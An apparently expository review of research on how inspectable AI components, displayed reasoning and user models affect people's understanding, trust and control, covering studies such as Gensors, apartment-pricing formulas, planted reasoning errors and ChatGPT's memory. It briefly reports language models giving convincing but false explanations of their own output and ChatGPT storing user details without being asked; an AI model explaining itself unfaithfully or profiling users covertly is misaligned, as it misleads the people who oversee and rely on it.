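Chen and colleagues decided against asking a chatbot why it gave an answer, though that would be simpler, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own output. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it, so it isn't an intermediate output.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, by contrast, can affect that answer, because the model produces text one piece at a time and everything it has written so far becomes input for the next piece. On some tasks the answer has to depend on the written steps. The Transformer of Wies and colleagues, for example, learned the parity task only when its training included the intermediate results, so a person who reads those steps is reading the calculation itself.

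On an easier question, the model may be able to compute the answer without the steps. The question is still in the input when the model writes its conclusion, so it can always affect the conclusion without going through the reasoning. Koh and colleagues describe the same problem in networks whose second stage receives both the concepts and the original input. Correcting a concept in such a network has some effect, but the input can still influence the answer directly.

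As with a concept layer, the remedy is to change a step and let the model continue from there. In the parity task, changing one intermediate result from odd to even should flip the final answer. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the model may have corrected the error later, so someone has to read the steps that follow to find out.

SimLingo shows why the test is necessary. Before this driving system hit pedestrians, it described cars and cyclists that did not exist. This could have happened in two ways. The network may have mistaken the pedestrians for a cyclist and driven accordingly, in which case the description was an accurate account of a bad decision. Or the descriptions may have had little to do with the steering. An engineer would need to fix different things in each case, but couldn't tell from the descriptions alone which had occurred.

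## Experiments on what inspectable parts do for users' understanding and trust

A readable output can be causally faithful and still be useless to the person reading it, who may misread it, ignore it, or become less careful simply because it is there. Experiments have tested how people respond to such outputs, but they often combine four outcomes that don't always occur together.

A parent might set up a camera alert to warn her when a room is unsafe for her toddler. She may feel that she understands the alert and say that she trusts it, and a questionnaire can record both. If she can predict when it will go off, *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) would call the alert "simulatable". She may also notice when it has missed an open window. To find out whether she can predict the alert or catch its mistakes, researchers have to give her cases and check her answers.

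### Alerts built from separate criteria

In *Gensors*, Liu, Fiannaca and colleagues (2025) gave people a tool for building alerts of this kind. The user describes what the camera should watch for and splits the request into criteria, such as whether any objects are placed precariously. A fast version of Google's Gemini model checks each criterion separately, and the tool shows a green or red label with a short description of what the model found. A slower version then weighs the results and gives a verdict. Users can replace this last step with a fixed rule, such as requiring every criterion to pass.

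Twelve people from the researchers' own institution each built one alert with Gensors and another by writing and revising a single prompt, with 25 minutes for each. One alert was for a cluttered desk and the other for a room unsafe for a toddler, and the order of the tools and tasks varied. The participants then rated both tools from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Separate criteria | Single prompt |
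|---|---|---|
| Control over the alert | 6.26 | 4.5 |
| Understanding what the model could and could not detect | 6.08 | 4.17 |
| Thinking through and communicating their requirements | 6.42 | 4.17 |
| Ability to test the alert | 6.25 | 4.95 |

The first three differences were statistically significant. The difference in perceived ability to test was not, but a real difference of that size could easily go undetected with only 12 people.

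Some participants' behavior suggests that the separate criteria gave them real information. One man using the single prompt wanted to be alerted to objects that might fall on a child. He put a board on the edge of a bed, but the model kept labeling the room safe without mentioning the board, and he never found out whether it had checked for falling objects. Another man, using Gensors, saw under one criterion that the model had counted more than eight objects on his desk but had not treated them as clutter. He specified that more than four objects counted as clutter and moved on to the next criterion.

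But the rating for understanding is weak evidence that participants understood the model. Liu and colleagues did not test whether participants could predict when an alert would go off, or whether alerts built with Gensors were more accurate. Gensors also suggested criteria and situations to test, so participants may have been rating that help rather than the separation into parts. The participants were also technically skilled staff comparing their colleagues' new tool with a plain text box.

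The descriptions could be wrong too. For one woman's bedroom, Gensors suggested a criterion about whether the toilet lid was closed, although the room had no toilet. She could see that mistake, but an invented detail she couldn't check might have added to her sense of understanding as much as a true one. Even correct labels don't fully explain the verdict when a second model decides how to weigh them. A user can work out the verdict from the labels only if she has chosen a fixed rule for combining them.

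The ratings from the chatbot dashboard study have a similar weakness, unlike the later prediction tests with Motional's concept display.

### Explaining a system that is often unsure

In 2009, Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami studied explanations of context-aware systems, which infer a user's situation from sensors and act on it without waiting for a command. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's decisions, with different kinds of explanation, and then took a test of their understanding. Explanations of why the system had acted as it did improved understanding and strengthened trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to weaker but still adequate understanding.

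In 2011, Lim and Dey studied how explanations affect people's impressions of a system that is often unsure. Their large controlled study used two applications, one that responded to the user's location and one that responded to sounds. Explanations improved people's impressions of an application when it was highly certain, but worsened them when it displayed low certainty despite behaving appropriately.

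A hearing aid could easily have this problem. Suppose the aid in the café correctly switches to the music programme, and the phone app shows "music 41%, speech in noise 38%". The wearer can hear the piano, but she learns that the aid nearly switched to the opposite settings. She may now think less of it, even though it did what she wanted.

Whether that is a bad result depends on how often the aid is right in such scenes, which a measure of people's impressions can't show. If it chooses correctly only 41% of the time, her lower opinion is accurate, and the display has prepared her for the next mistake. If it nearly always chooses correctly and its percentages are too cautious, the display has led her to give up a useful automatic setting.

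Unsteady output can also help someone still building the system. The alerts in Gensors sometimes switched back and forth between "cluttered" and "uncluttered" while the desk stayed the same. Three participants took this to mean the model was unsure and used it as a cue to refine their instructions.

### A visible formula and an obvious mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured prediction and error correction separately in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which used either two features of the apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some saw the formula itself and others saw only its result. Everyone who had the formula's help saw the same apartments and suggested prices, so any difference in their behaviour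 must have come from how the formula was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the formula's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own.

People who could see the two-feature formula predicted its suggestions best. They were also slightly more confident in the suggestions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, than people who saw only the results of the eight-feature formula. But they followed the suggestions no more closely, even though the formula was more accurate on average than they were.

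The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, including $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that a one-bedroom home hardly needs. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the suggested price less than people who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a formula gave better estimates than those who had one. A second experiment, with prices typical of the United States, produced much the same results.

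One explanation is that people reading a formula pay less attention to the apartment. The third experiment gave some support for this. Participants priced every apartment before they knew there would be a formula, and those who then saw it in full corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. However, this experiment also had a shorter practice phase and mixed the unusual apartments in with the others, so the early estimates may not be the reason for the improvement.

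The fourth experiment tested this more directly by showing some participants a note that an apartment had an unusual layout. With the note, people who saw the formula did about as well on the unusual apartments as people who did not see the formula. Without the note, people who saw the formula again did worse.

This is a good reason to point out a case's unusual feature to users, but someone has to know which cases are unusual. A developer could generate such notes by comparing each new case with the training data. That would work for three bathrooms and one bedroom if the comparison includes the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, but not for a feature that the system never records.

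The formula is also a rather favourable case for inspection. It is the complete calculation, so it is causally faithful by design, and anybody can check it with a calculator. Few parts of a modern AI system are that simple. But the participants were laypeople recruited online, and an experienced estate agent might notice the bathrooms however the formula was displayed.

### Raising trust and placing it well

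In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined the results of 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. The correlation does not show whether the systems deserved that trust.

Trust can also lead people to accept bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) studied cases in which people first disagreed with an AI system and then decided whether to change their minds. At higher levels of reported trust, people accepted bad advice more often (over-reliance, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78 depending on the task) and rejected good advice less often (under-reliance, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.74). These correlations are based on averages across the interactions at each level of trust, so the link for any one person is probably weaker.

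Average reliance can't show whether users' trust is calibrated either. Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, 70 of them right, and two groups of users each accept 70 suggestions.

| | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 |
| Group B | 66 of 70 | 4 of 30 | 92 |

A good decision means accepting a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one. Group A accepts seven suggestions in ten, whether they are right or wrong. Group B accepts suggestions just as often, but mostly when they are right. Recording only how often people accept suggestions would show no difference between the groups.

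To see what an explanation can change, let p be the share of suggestions that are right, a the share of right suggestions that users accept, and b the share of wrong ones they accept. Then

reliance = p × a + (1 − p) × b,

good decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

A merely persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept the system's answers by the same amount, d, whether the answers are right or wrong. If the system is right with probability p, the share of good decisions changes by (2p − 1) × d, which is positive when the system is right more than half the time. An explanation that makes people less critical can therefore still improve their results, as long as accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one.

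The benefit disappears if a context shift makes the system unreliable. Suppose only 40 suggestions in 100 are now right. If Group A still accepts 70, 42 of them are wrong, and it makes 46 good decisions. If Group B can still tell right from wrong equally well, it accepts about 38 right suggestions and 8 wrong ones, and makes about 90 good decisions. Group B now relies on the system less often, even though no one told the group that conditions had changed.

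### Reading a chatbot's reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how displayed reasoning affects people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave high-school graduates hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

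| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Gap (a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The group that saw only the system's answers accepted 57.3% of them, as did the group that saw arguments for and against each answer. As in the worked example, the two groups relied on the system equally often, but one was better at judging when to rely on it.

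Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Their figures support a milder conclusion. The full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and did not change how many wrong ones they accepted, so the gap between the two was as wide as with the two-sided arguments. The claim that reasoning persuades people either way fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. An overseer mainly needs reasoning to help them reject wrong answers, and the full reasoning did not do that. The two-sided arguments may have, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% could be chance.

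Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so the explanations that people most often found helpful played no part in producing the answers.

When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were correct in 55.8% of their judgments. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% and were correct in 66.7%. Answers with confusing reasoning were wrong more often than not, so people were usually right to distrust them. If developers made the reasoning easier to read, they might remove this clue that an answer is wrong.

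### Errors that readers notice and errors they miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice in displayed reasoning. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short moral scenario, along with a model's reasoning and verdict. In most cases, they had planted an error in the reasoning.

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
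|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| A missing step or fact | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can find a contradiction in the text and can check an invented detail against the picture, but to notice an omission they have to think of the missing information themselves. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six current models and found that omissions were the most common type of error.

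Any readable part can leave out relevant information. The list of concepts in the cancer example left out whether the disease had spread, and Motional's planner did not receive cyclists as an input. Even when everything a part shows is correct, users still have to notice what is missing.

Confident wording, such as "without doubt", lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If half of readers would report an error in neutral wording, about 38% would report it in confident wording. Their trust ratings stayed the same, so a study that measured only trust would have missed the effect.

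Park and colleagues found that trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82), and take this as a sign that people trust flawed reasoning when they like its conclusion. That probably happens, but trust was also partly calibrated. It fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or a made-up claim, and people who reported an error tended to trust the system less. Someone who spots a contradiction has good reason both to disagree with the verdict and to distrust the system, which would produce a high correlation without any blind trust. The clearest failure was with omissions, which most people didn't notice and which hardly reduced trust.

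The format of the reasoning also affects how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people check GPT-5's solutions, some with a planted error, in six formats. The most popular format, preferred overall by 26% of participants, set out a plan and then carried it out. Participants found the planted error in 57.1% of the flawed solutions in this format and reported an error in 19.2% of the correct ones. With plain step-by-step text, which 22% preferred, they found the planted error in 95.5% of the flawed solutions and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct ones.

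Each of these percentages comes from roughly 25 judgements, so the difference in false alarms amounts to about three people. The difference in errors found is larger and harder to dismiss. A third format split the problem into smaller ones and solved them in order, much as a modular system might. People located 90.5% of its errors but also had the highest rate of false alarms, 20.8%, because the more visible structure gave them more places to suspect a mistake.

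### When showing the parts helps

Lim and colleagues cite two earlier papers that explain much of this. Fok and Weld (2024) argued that an explanation helps only if the user can check the answer with it, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people check only when doing so takes little enough effort. A part is therefore most useful when there are few others to read, it bears on the mistake in question, and the user has time to act.

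The apartment experiments show that too many visible parts can make a system harder to understand. People who saw all eight features with their weights were worse than any other group at predicting what the formula would suggest, and they strayed furthest from its suggestions on ordinary apartments. Extra material can also distract people who need no help. In a study by Palod and colleagues, some participants said they already knew the answer to a problem. Among them, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, and those who also saw its full reasoning did so 63.6% of the time. These groups were small, and the pattern reversed among people who said they could not solve the problem, who scored 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the reasoning.

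Relevance probably matters more than the number of parts. The bathroom figure was relevant to the formula's mistake, but people made little use of it until a note drew their attention to the apartment's layout. Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when they were shown sources or inconsistencies in the explanation, both of which give the reader something specific to check.

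A confidence score is a less specific warning. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues also describe, such scores brought people's trust closer to the system's actual reliability but did not improve their decisions. If the scores are accurate, about three in ten answers scored at 70% will be wrong, but the score doesn't help the user work out which ones.

Time pressure is the condition these experiments test least. Participants judged apartments or chemistry answers without having to decide as quickly as a driver does. Most also knew that finding mistakes was part of their task, and Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong. People who use a system that is nearly always right have much less reason to keep checking its work. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that eight of nine experienced users said they reviewed a model's reasoning sometimes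 or often, but the study selected people who were very familiar with such models. The experiments' results are therefore probably too optimistic for a driver, and perhaps about right for an audiologist reading a hearing aid's log between appointments.

False reassurance is most likely when every visible part looks fine. If the parent's alert has criteria for sharp objects, choking hazards and things that might fall, all three labels can be green while the window is open. With a single prompt, she would have seen only an unexplained "safe" and perhaps walked over to look. Gensors partly addresses this problem by suggesting criteria the user has not thought of. Many participants had overlooked uncovered power outlets until the tool suggested checking for them. But one participant found the suggestions "too easy to say yes to" and worried that people would accept the list instead of thinking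 about what they wanted the alert to detect.

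## Surveys and interviews on how much people want to see and control

In experiments such as the one with Gensors, participants looked at a system's parts because the task required it, but people using a product decide for themselves whether to look, what to correct and when to let the system act without asking. To find out what they want, researchers have shown people what an AI system could conclude about them and surveyed thousands of others about hypothetical systems. The answers vary with the stakes and with how researchers worded the choice.

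### Turning computer use into sentences about a person

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built a general user model (GUM), which records what a person does on a computer and draws conclusions from it, such as that the person is preparing for a friend's wedding. It keeps these conclusions as a list of plain English sentences, each with a confidence score. The user can edit or delete sentences and add new ones.

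First, a program takes screenshots as the user types and clicks, and a vision model describes them in text. An audit step then compares each of these observations with what the GUM already holds about how the user tends to share information, and blocks anything the user probably wouldn't want recorded, such as a bank password.

Next, a language model explains what the observation suggests about the user, writes a sentence and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. It also estimates how quickly the sentence will go out of date. For example, being a PhD student lasts longer than eating an ice cream. A search step finds earlier sentences on the same subject, and the language model revises them using the new evidence. In the paper's example, the GUM contains the sentence "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. The user then sends ice cream recipes to a colleague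 during a meeting. The revised sentence describes the user as regularly distracted by such recipes, with a confidence of 10. Contradictory evidence can lower the score.

Other programs can use these sentences as an intermediate output. Shaikh asked a language model connected to the GUM whether it was a good time to watch a film, and the model said no, citing an upcoming deadline. After Shaikh removed everything about the deadline from the GUM, the model recommended films. The GUM therefore passed an informal test of causal faithfulness. But the team's assistant, Gumbo, receives the underlying observations along with the sentences. If a user corrects a sentence but the descriptions of old screenshots remain, Gumbo could still draw the original conclusion from them.

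### How accurate the sentences were

In the main test, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into a GUM and marked ten of its sentences right or wrong. They marked 76% as right. Simpler versions without the search step did about as well (73–74%), but the search step made the confidence scores much better.

Shaikh and colleagues measured the quality of those confidence scores with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a correct sentence and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. The full system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 without the search step.

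The paper describes the full system as well calibrated, which seems generous, since giving every sentence a confidence of 0.76 would produce a Brier score of about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24). In a second test, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days. They judged 79% of the sentences to be right, but the Brier score was 0.28, clearly worse than the 0.17 that a constant confidence of 0.79 would have produced. The confidence scores were still somewhat informative, since every email-based sentence with the highest confidence was right. Most of the error came from underconfidence, so an assistant that asked its user to confirm every doubtful sentence would often ask about things it already had right.

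Some of the confident sentences were wrong too. One participant found that the GUM had treated a phishing email as evidence of the participant's interests. Because the conclusion was written out, the participant could see the mistake and trace its source. By contrast, *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes Coco, an agent that learns mainly from implicit signals in the user's behaviour. The paper leaves editable preferences to future work.

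### Showing people what a chatbot could infer

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) adapted the GUM to study how people react to such conclusions. Their tool extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and draws inferences from those facts. For example, if a user asks for help with a sick leave note, the request is a fact, and "may feel work pressure while sick" is an inference. The tool links each inference to the messages behind it.

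Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored the inferences drawn from their own histories. Each user picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as relationships, interests and goals. The tool then added the remaining inference it ranked most sensitive in each category. One person had an inference missing, so the participants rated 215 in all.

These were examples of what a language model could infer. ChatGPT may never have made these inferences, and correcting one in the tool would not have changed its next answer. Chen and colleagues' chatbot dashboard read the model's internal activity, so what it showed was closer to what the chatbot used.

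Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 3.97 out of 5. They tended to be more comfortable with inferences they found more useful (a correlation of 0.61). Afterwards, they reported feeling much more interested (4.33) than afraid (1.72) or upset (1.67). Several said the tool showed them patterns in their lives that they had not noticed, and one compared it to a journal.

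The setting probably helped as well, since the participants were mostly young, knew AI well and were looking at a page whose contents the researchers collected only with permission. The questionnaire also counts "alert" and "attentive" as positive feelings, though a worried person may feel both. One woman reported both interest and distress after an inference about persevering under strain reminded her of caring for someone while taking demanding courses.

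Fourteen of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Even if they had been a random sample of users, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 91%. They were volunteers from a university's participant pool, social media and personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of how people can react than of how common each reaction is.

### Wrong pictures and unexpected uses

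Some discomfort came from being misrepresented. Participants rated 22 of the inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool took a detail from a job advertisement that a person had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about that person. In another, it inferred a lasting habit from a single request.

Participants also objected to accurate inferences when the system seemed to use their words in ways they had not intended. They rated 166 inferences as accurate but thought 23 of these were not worth the system having. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", from which the tool inferred an interest in acting.

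Surprise made intrusive inferences much less acceptable.

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The bottom two rows are the more informative comparison, because people will naturally feel less comfortable with something they call intrusive. These rows suggest that telling people in advance what a system can infer might reduce discomfort, but the middle row includes only 12 inferences and the study did not test advance warnings.

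The participants wanted different controls for different problems. They wanted to correct or withdraw wrong inferences. They were willing to let the system keep some accurate ones if nobody else could use them, and wanted others to expire when the task was over. Several also wanted to approve any sharing outside the platform. A single switch that turns personalisation off would not offer these choices. To make them, participants relied on the original messages, which showed whether the tool had misread something or invented it.

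People's comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference and for what. Average comfort was 3.75 when the chatbot's provider would use it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers would use it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside tools would use it to take actions. Monteiro and colleagues paired each recipient with one purpose, so it is unclear whether people objected more to the recipient or to the purpose. About half of the participants also found outside tools that take actions too abstract to tell apart from advertising. Their answers may well change as they gain experience with such tools.

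### Accepting automation despite a loss of control

In 2003, Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey found that people were willing to give up some control for a useful service. They compared three levels of automation in mobile phone applications. *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (Nova, 2007) quotes their definitions and results. With "personalization", users specify in advance how the phone should behave in a given situation, for example by setting a silent profile for meetings. With "passive context-awareness", the phone shows what it has sensed, such as that a meeting has begun, and the user decides what to change. With "active context-awareness", the phone makes the change itself, for example by switching to silent when a meeting begins.

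Participants in Barkhuus and Dey's study felt less in control of context-aware applications but preferred them to personalization. Barkhuus and Dey had expected people to prefer personalization. They concluded that people accept a lot of automation as long as its usefulness outweighs the loss of control. They also warned that people may like an automatic service at first but grow frustrated and eventually turn it off.

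That conclusion would fit almost any result unless someone measures usefulness separately, as Monteiro and colleagues later did. One of their participants would tolerate feeling "a little creeped out" if the chatbot saved time. However, participants were more cautious about software that acts for them. One wanted to check its actions "at least initially", which suggests people might accept more automation after watching it work.

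*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered a question about who should make a diagnosis, 73% wanted doctors and AI to work together, with the doctor making the final decision. Another 7% wanted doctors to diagnose without AI, and 4% wanted AI to diagnose alone.

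### Explanations or accuracy?

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, participants rated how important it was for each of 20 kinds of AI system to be explainable, even if the system was accurate. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not clearly differ between systems that made the decision and systems that only advised a person.

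The researchers then described the same five tasks, including vaccine allocation, in several versions to separate the effect of the stakes from other differences between these systems. Raising the stakes increased the importance of an explanation by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, and making the resource scarce increased it by 0.49.

Participants answered differently when they had to give up accuracy for an explanation. They placed a slider between a "completely accurate" system that nobody could explain and a "completely explainable" one that was not at all accurate. On average they favoured accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. The average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many people preferred the explainable side. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes,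 which may have made accuracy more attractive.

Later surveys and a deliberative study in Britain produced apparently conflicting results.

| Who answered | How they chose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | A slider from full accuracy to full explainability | A modest lean towards accuracy |
| Hospital patients in 43 countries | High accuracy with a comprehensible decision path, or higher accuracy without one | 70% chose the comprehensible path |
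| Dermatology patients | A survey that estimates how much weight people give to each feature | Explainability 26.6%, accuracy 20.6% |
| UK citizens' juries, healthcare cases | A more accurate or a more explainable system | 86–92% chose accuracy |

The results for hospital patients come from Busch and colleagues. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes the dermatology survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues and gives the percentages for the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* covers the juries in detail. Each had 18 members, who spent five days considering the question. In cases outside healthcare, the juries valued explainability at least as much as accuracy.

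Much of the conflict could come from differences in how much accuracy people had to give up. The hospital patients could choose an explainable system that was already highly accurate, and the survey did not specify how much more accurate the other one was. A patient might reasonably choose an explainable system that is right 95% of the time over an opaque one that is right 96% of the time, but choose the opaque one if the explainable one were right only 70% of the time. Her choices would look contradictory in a table like the one above, although her preferences had not changed. Researchers could find the point at which people switch by asking about several specific accuracy gaps.

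Even that survey would measure only how much people value an explanation they expect to be useful. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the complete formula corrected its mistakes less well than people who couldn't.

### When accuracy is equal

Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, told 150 people in the United States that three kinds of AI were equally accurate, which removed the trade-off with accuracy. The first could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way, while the other's reasoning mirrored that of "a thoughtful, informed person".

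A clear majority chose the humanlike reasoning in five of 16 domains, including moral dilemmas, bail decisions and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference when the task was predicting the weather or scheduling meetings. When asked about self-driving cars and kidney transplants, more than half considered it essential or very desirable to be able to adjust the AI's reasoning. But when both systems were easy to understand, they ranked a humanlike one that nobody could modify above an unfamiliar one that they could modify.

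This is useful evidence that stakes matter, but the descriptions favoured one option, since few people would turn down thoughtful, informed reasoning for reasoning that "can feel unfamiliar or foreign". The paper also argues for building AI that reasons like its users, but participants read a description of a generally sensible person. Someone might want an AI to reason carefully about bail without wanting it to reason as they do.

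Expertise also affects what people want from an explanation. Keswani and colleagues cite work by Corti and colleagues (2024), in which physicians wanted explanations that used the language of their practice and referred to familiar evidence such as test results. But other studies they cite found that experts often misread AI explanations. The dermatology patients with experience of AI gave explainability even more weight than the others did (29.5%, against 16.0% for accuracy). The survey can't show whether experience taught them to want explanations or whether people who like explanations are more likely to try AI.

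### What people say and how they choose

People's ratings of a system may not reveal how it affects their decisions. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI adviser tailored its arguments to some participants' circumstances without changing the recommendation or the evidence. Tailoring raised the share of people who reconsidered their decision from 35.0% to 59.2%, but had no detectable effect on how they rated the AI's quality, likeability or trustworthiness.

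Stated priorities can also be too general to guide a system. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI answers with the answers they reward. On average, people's stated priorities had almost no connection with how much they rewarded the text features that the researchers had chosen to represent those priorities. Requests about length were an exception and did match the weight people gave to length. A developer has to do much more interpretation when someone asks for "honest" answers than when someone asks for short ones.

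Behaviour can differ from stated wishes for other reasons too. Two of the five people who ran Gumbo sometimes forgot that it was recording their screens, and participants who had worried about privacy began to think of more data to give it. They may have decided the assistant was worth the risk, or they may have stopped thinking about the risk. All five knew the researchers directly or through someone else, and one said they would not have installed it without trusting the researchers. The study therefore can't show how many strangers would accept such a system from a company.

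### Why one default cannot suit everyone

Even these five people wanted to see different things. One felt validated when the GUM noted their stress about unread messages. Another found such sentences judgmental. A third wanted to see only the suggestions and hide sentences about their ability, even true ones. That participant also wanted the system to ask when it was unsure, for example, whether they knew how to use PowerPoint.

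Each question takes effort to answer, and *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) warns that frequent requests for confirmation can become disruptive. If a GUM produced 100 new sentences a day and its user spent 20 seconds checking each, the checking would take more than half an hour a day. In *Proactive Computing*, Lee (2026) argues that a system that waits for commands also burdens its users, because they have to notice a need and decide to ask.

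Gumbo's rule for interrupting shows why the right amount of asking differs from person to person. Let p be the probability that a suggestion is useful, B the benefit if it is, C₁ the cost of an unwanted interruption and C₂ the cost of holding back a useful suggestion. Gumbo interrupts if

p × B − (1 − p) × C₁ > −p × C₂,

which is the same as

p > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂).

Suppose B is 6 and C₂ is 1. For someone who hardly minds interruptions (C₁ = 3), a suggestion needs only a 30% chance of being useful. For someone who is concentrating and minds them a lot (C₁ = 9), it needs a 56% chance. Gumbo should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance to the first person but not the second. Gumbo has a language model estimate these values from the GUM, so a mistake about the person can also lead to a mistake about when to interrupt. Shaikh and colleagues added a limit of one suggestion per minute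 because too many still passed the test.

A majority preference is also not enough to choose a default for everyone. If the hospitals had given every patient the explainable system, 3,747 of those who answered the question would have got the one they had not chosen. The share choosing the explainable system also varied by region, from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America. Setting a default for each kind of information has a similar problem. In the ChatGPT study, people were most protective of inferences about relationships and least protective of those about interests, but opinions within each category varied so much that Monteiro and colleagues advise against banning whole categories.

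People therefore need a way to change the default, but they often lack one. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) describes some users who had limited their AI assistants to being simple tools and others who wanted to be remembered between conversations. Although these users were fairly young and technically fluent, their assistants offered no meaningful way to set such boundaries. The same person may also need different settings at different times, as the hearing-aid wearer does on different visits to the café.

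## What happened when chat assistants inferred users' needs out of sight

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since 2024, and in each version the software did more of the work of describing the user. In August 2025 the company also added a router that chose which of several models would answer a request. These changes reached far more people than any survey or experiment, but outsiders had no comparison group to examine. The public evidence consists of OpenAI's announcements and test scores, two studies of what ChatGPT had saved about its users, press reports and complaints.

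### From a list of notes to a written profile

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, was a list of saved details. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask the chatbot to remember something or let it pick up details itself, such as their toddler's love of jellyfish. Users could read and delete these details in the settings. From September 2024, a "Memory updated" notice appeared whenever the list changed.

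Users could therefore inspect this user model, but they had asked ChatGPT to save little of what was in it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of 2,050 saved memories, or 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates. A phrase search misses requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", but these are unlikely to account for most of the other 96%. In practice, users controlled ChatGPT's memory mostly by deleting what it had already saved, although OpenAI told them that they were in control of what it remembered.

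In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the effect when he uploaded a photograph of his dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025), in which Willison relies on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, explains that ChatGPT apparently kept a detailed summary of his earlier conversations and inserted it at the start of every new one. Users could switch the feature off, but Willison had to type a prompt that listed the summary's internal headings to read his own.

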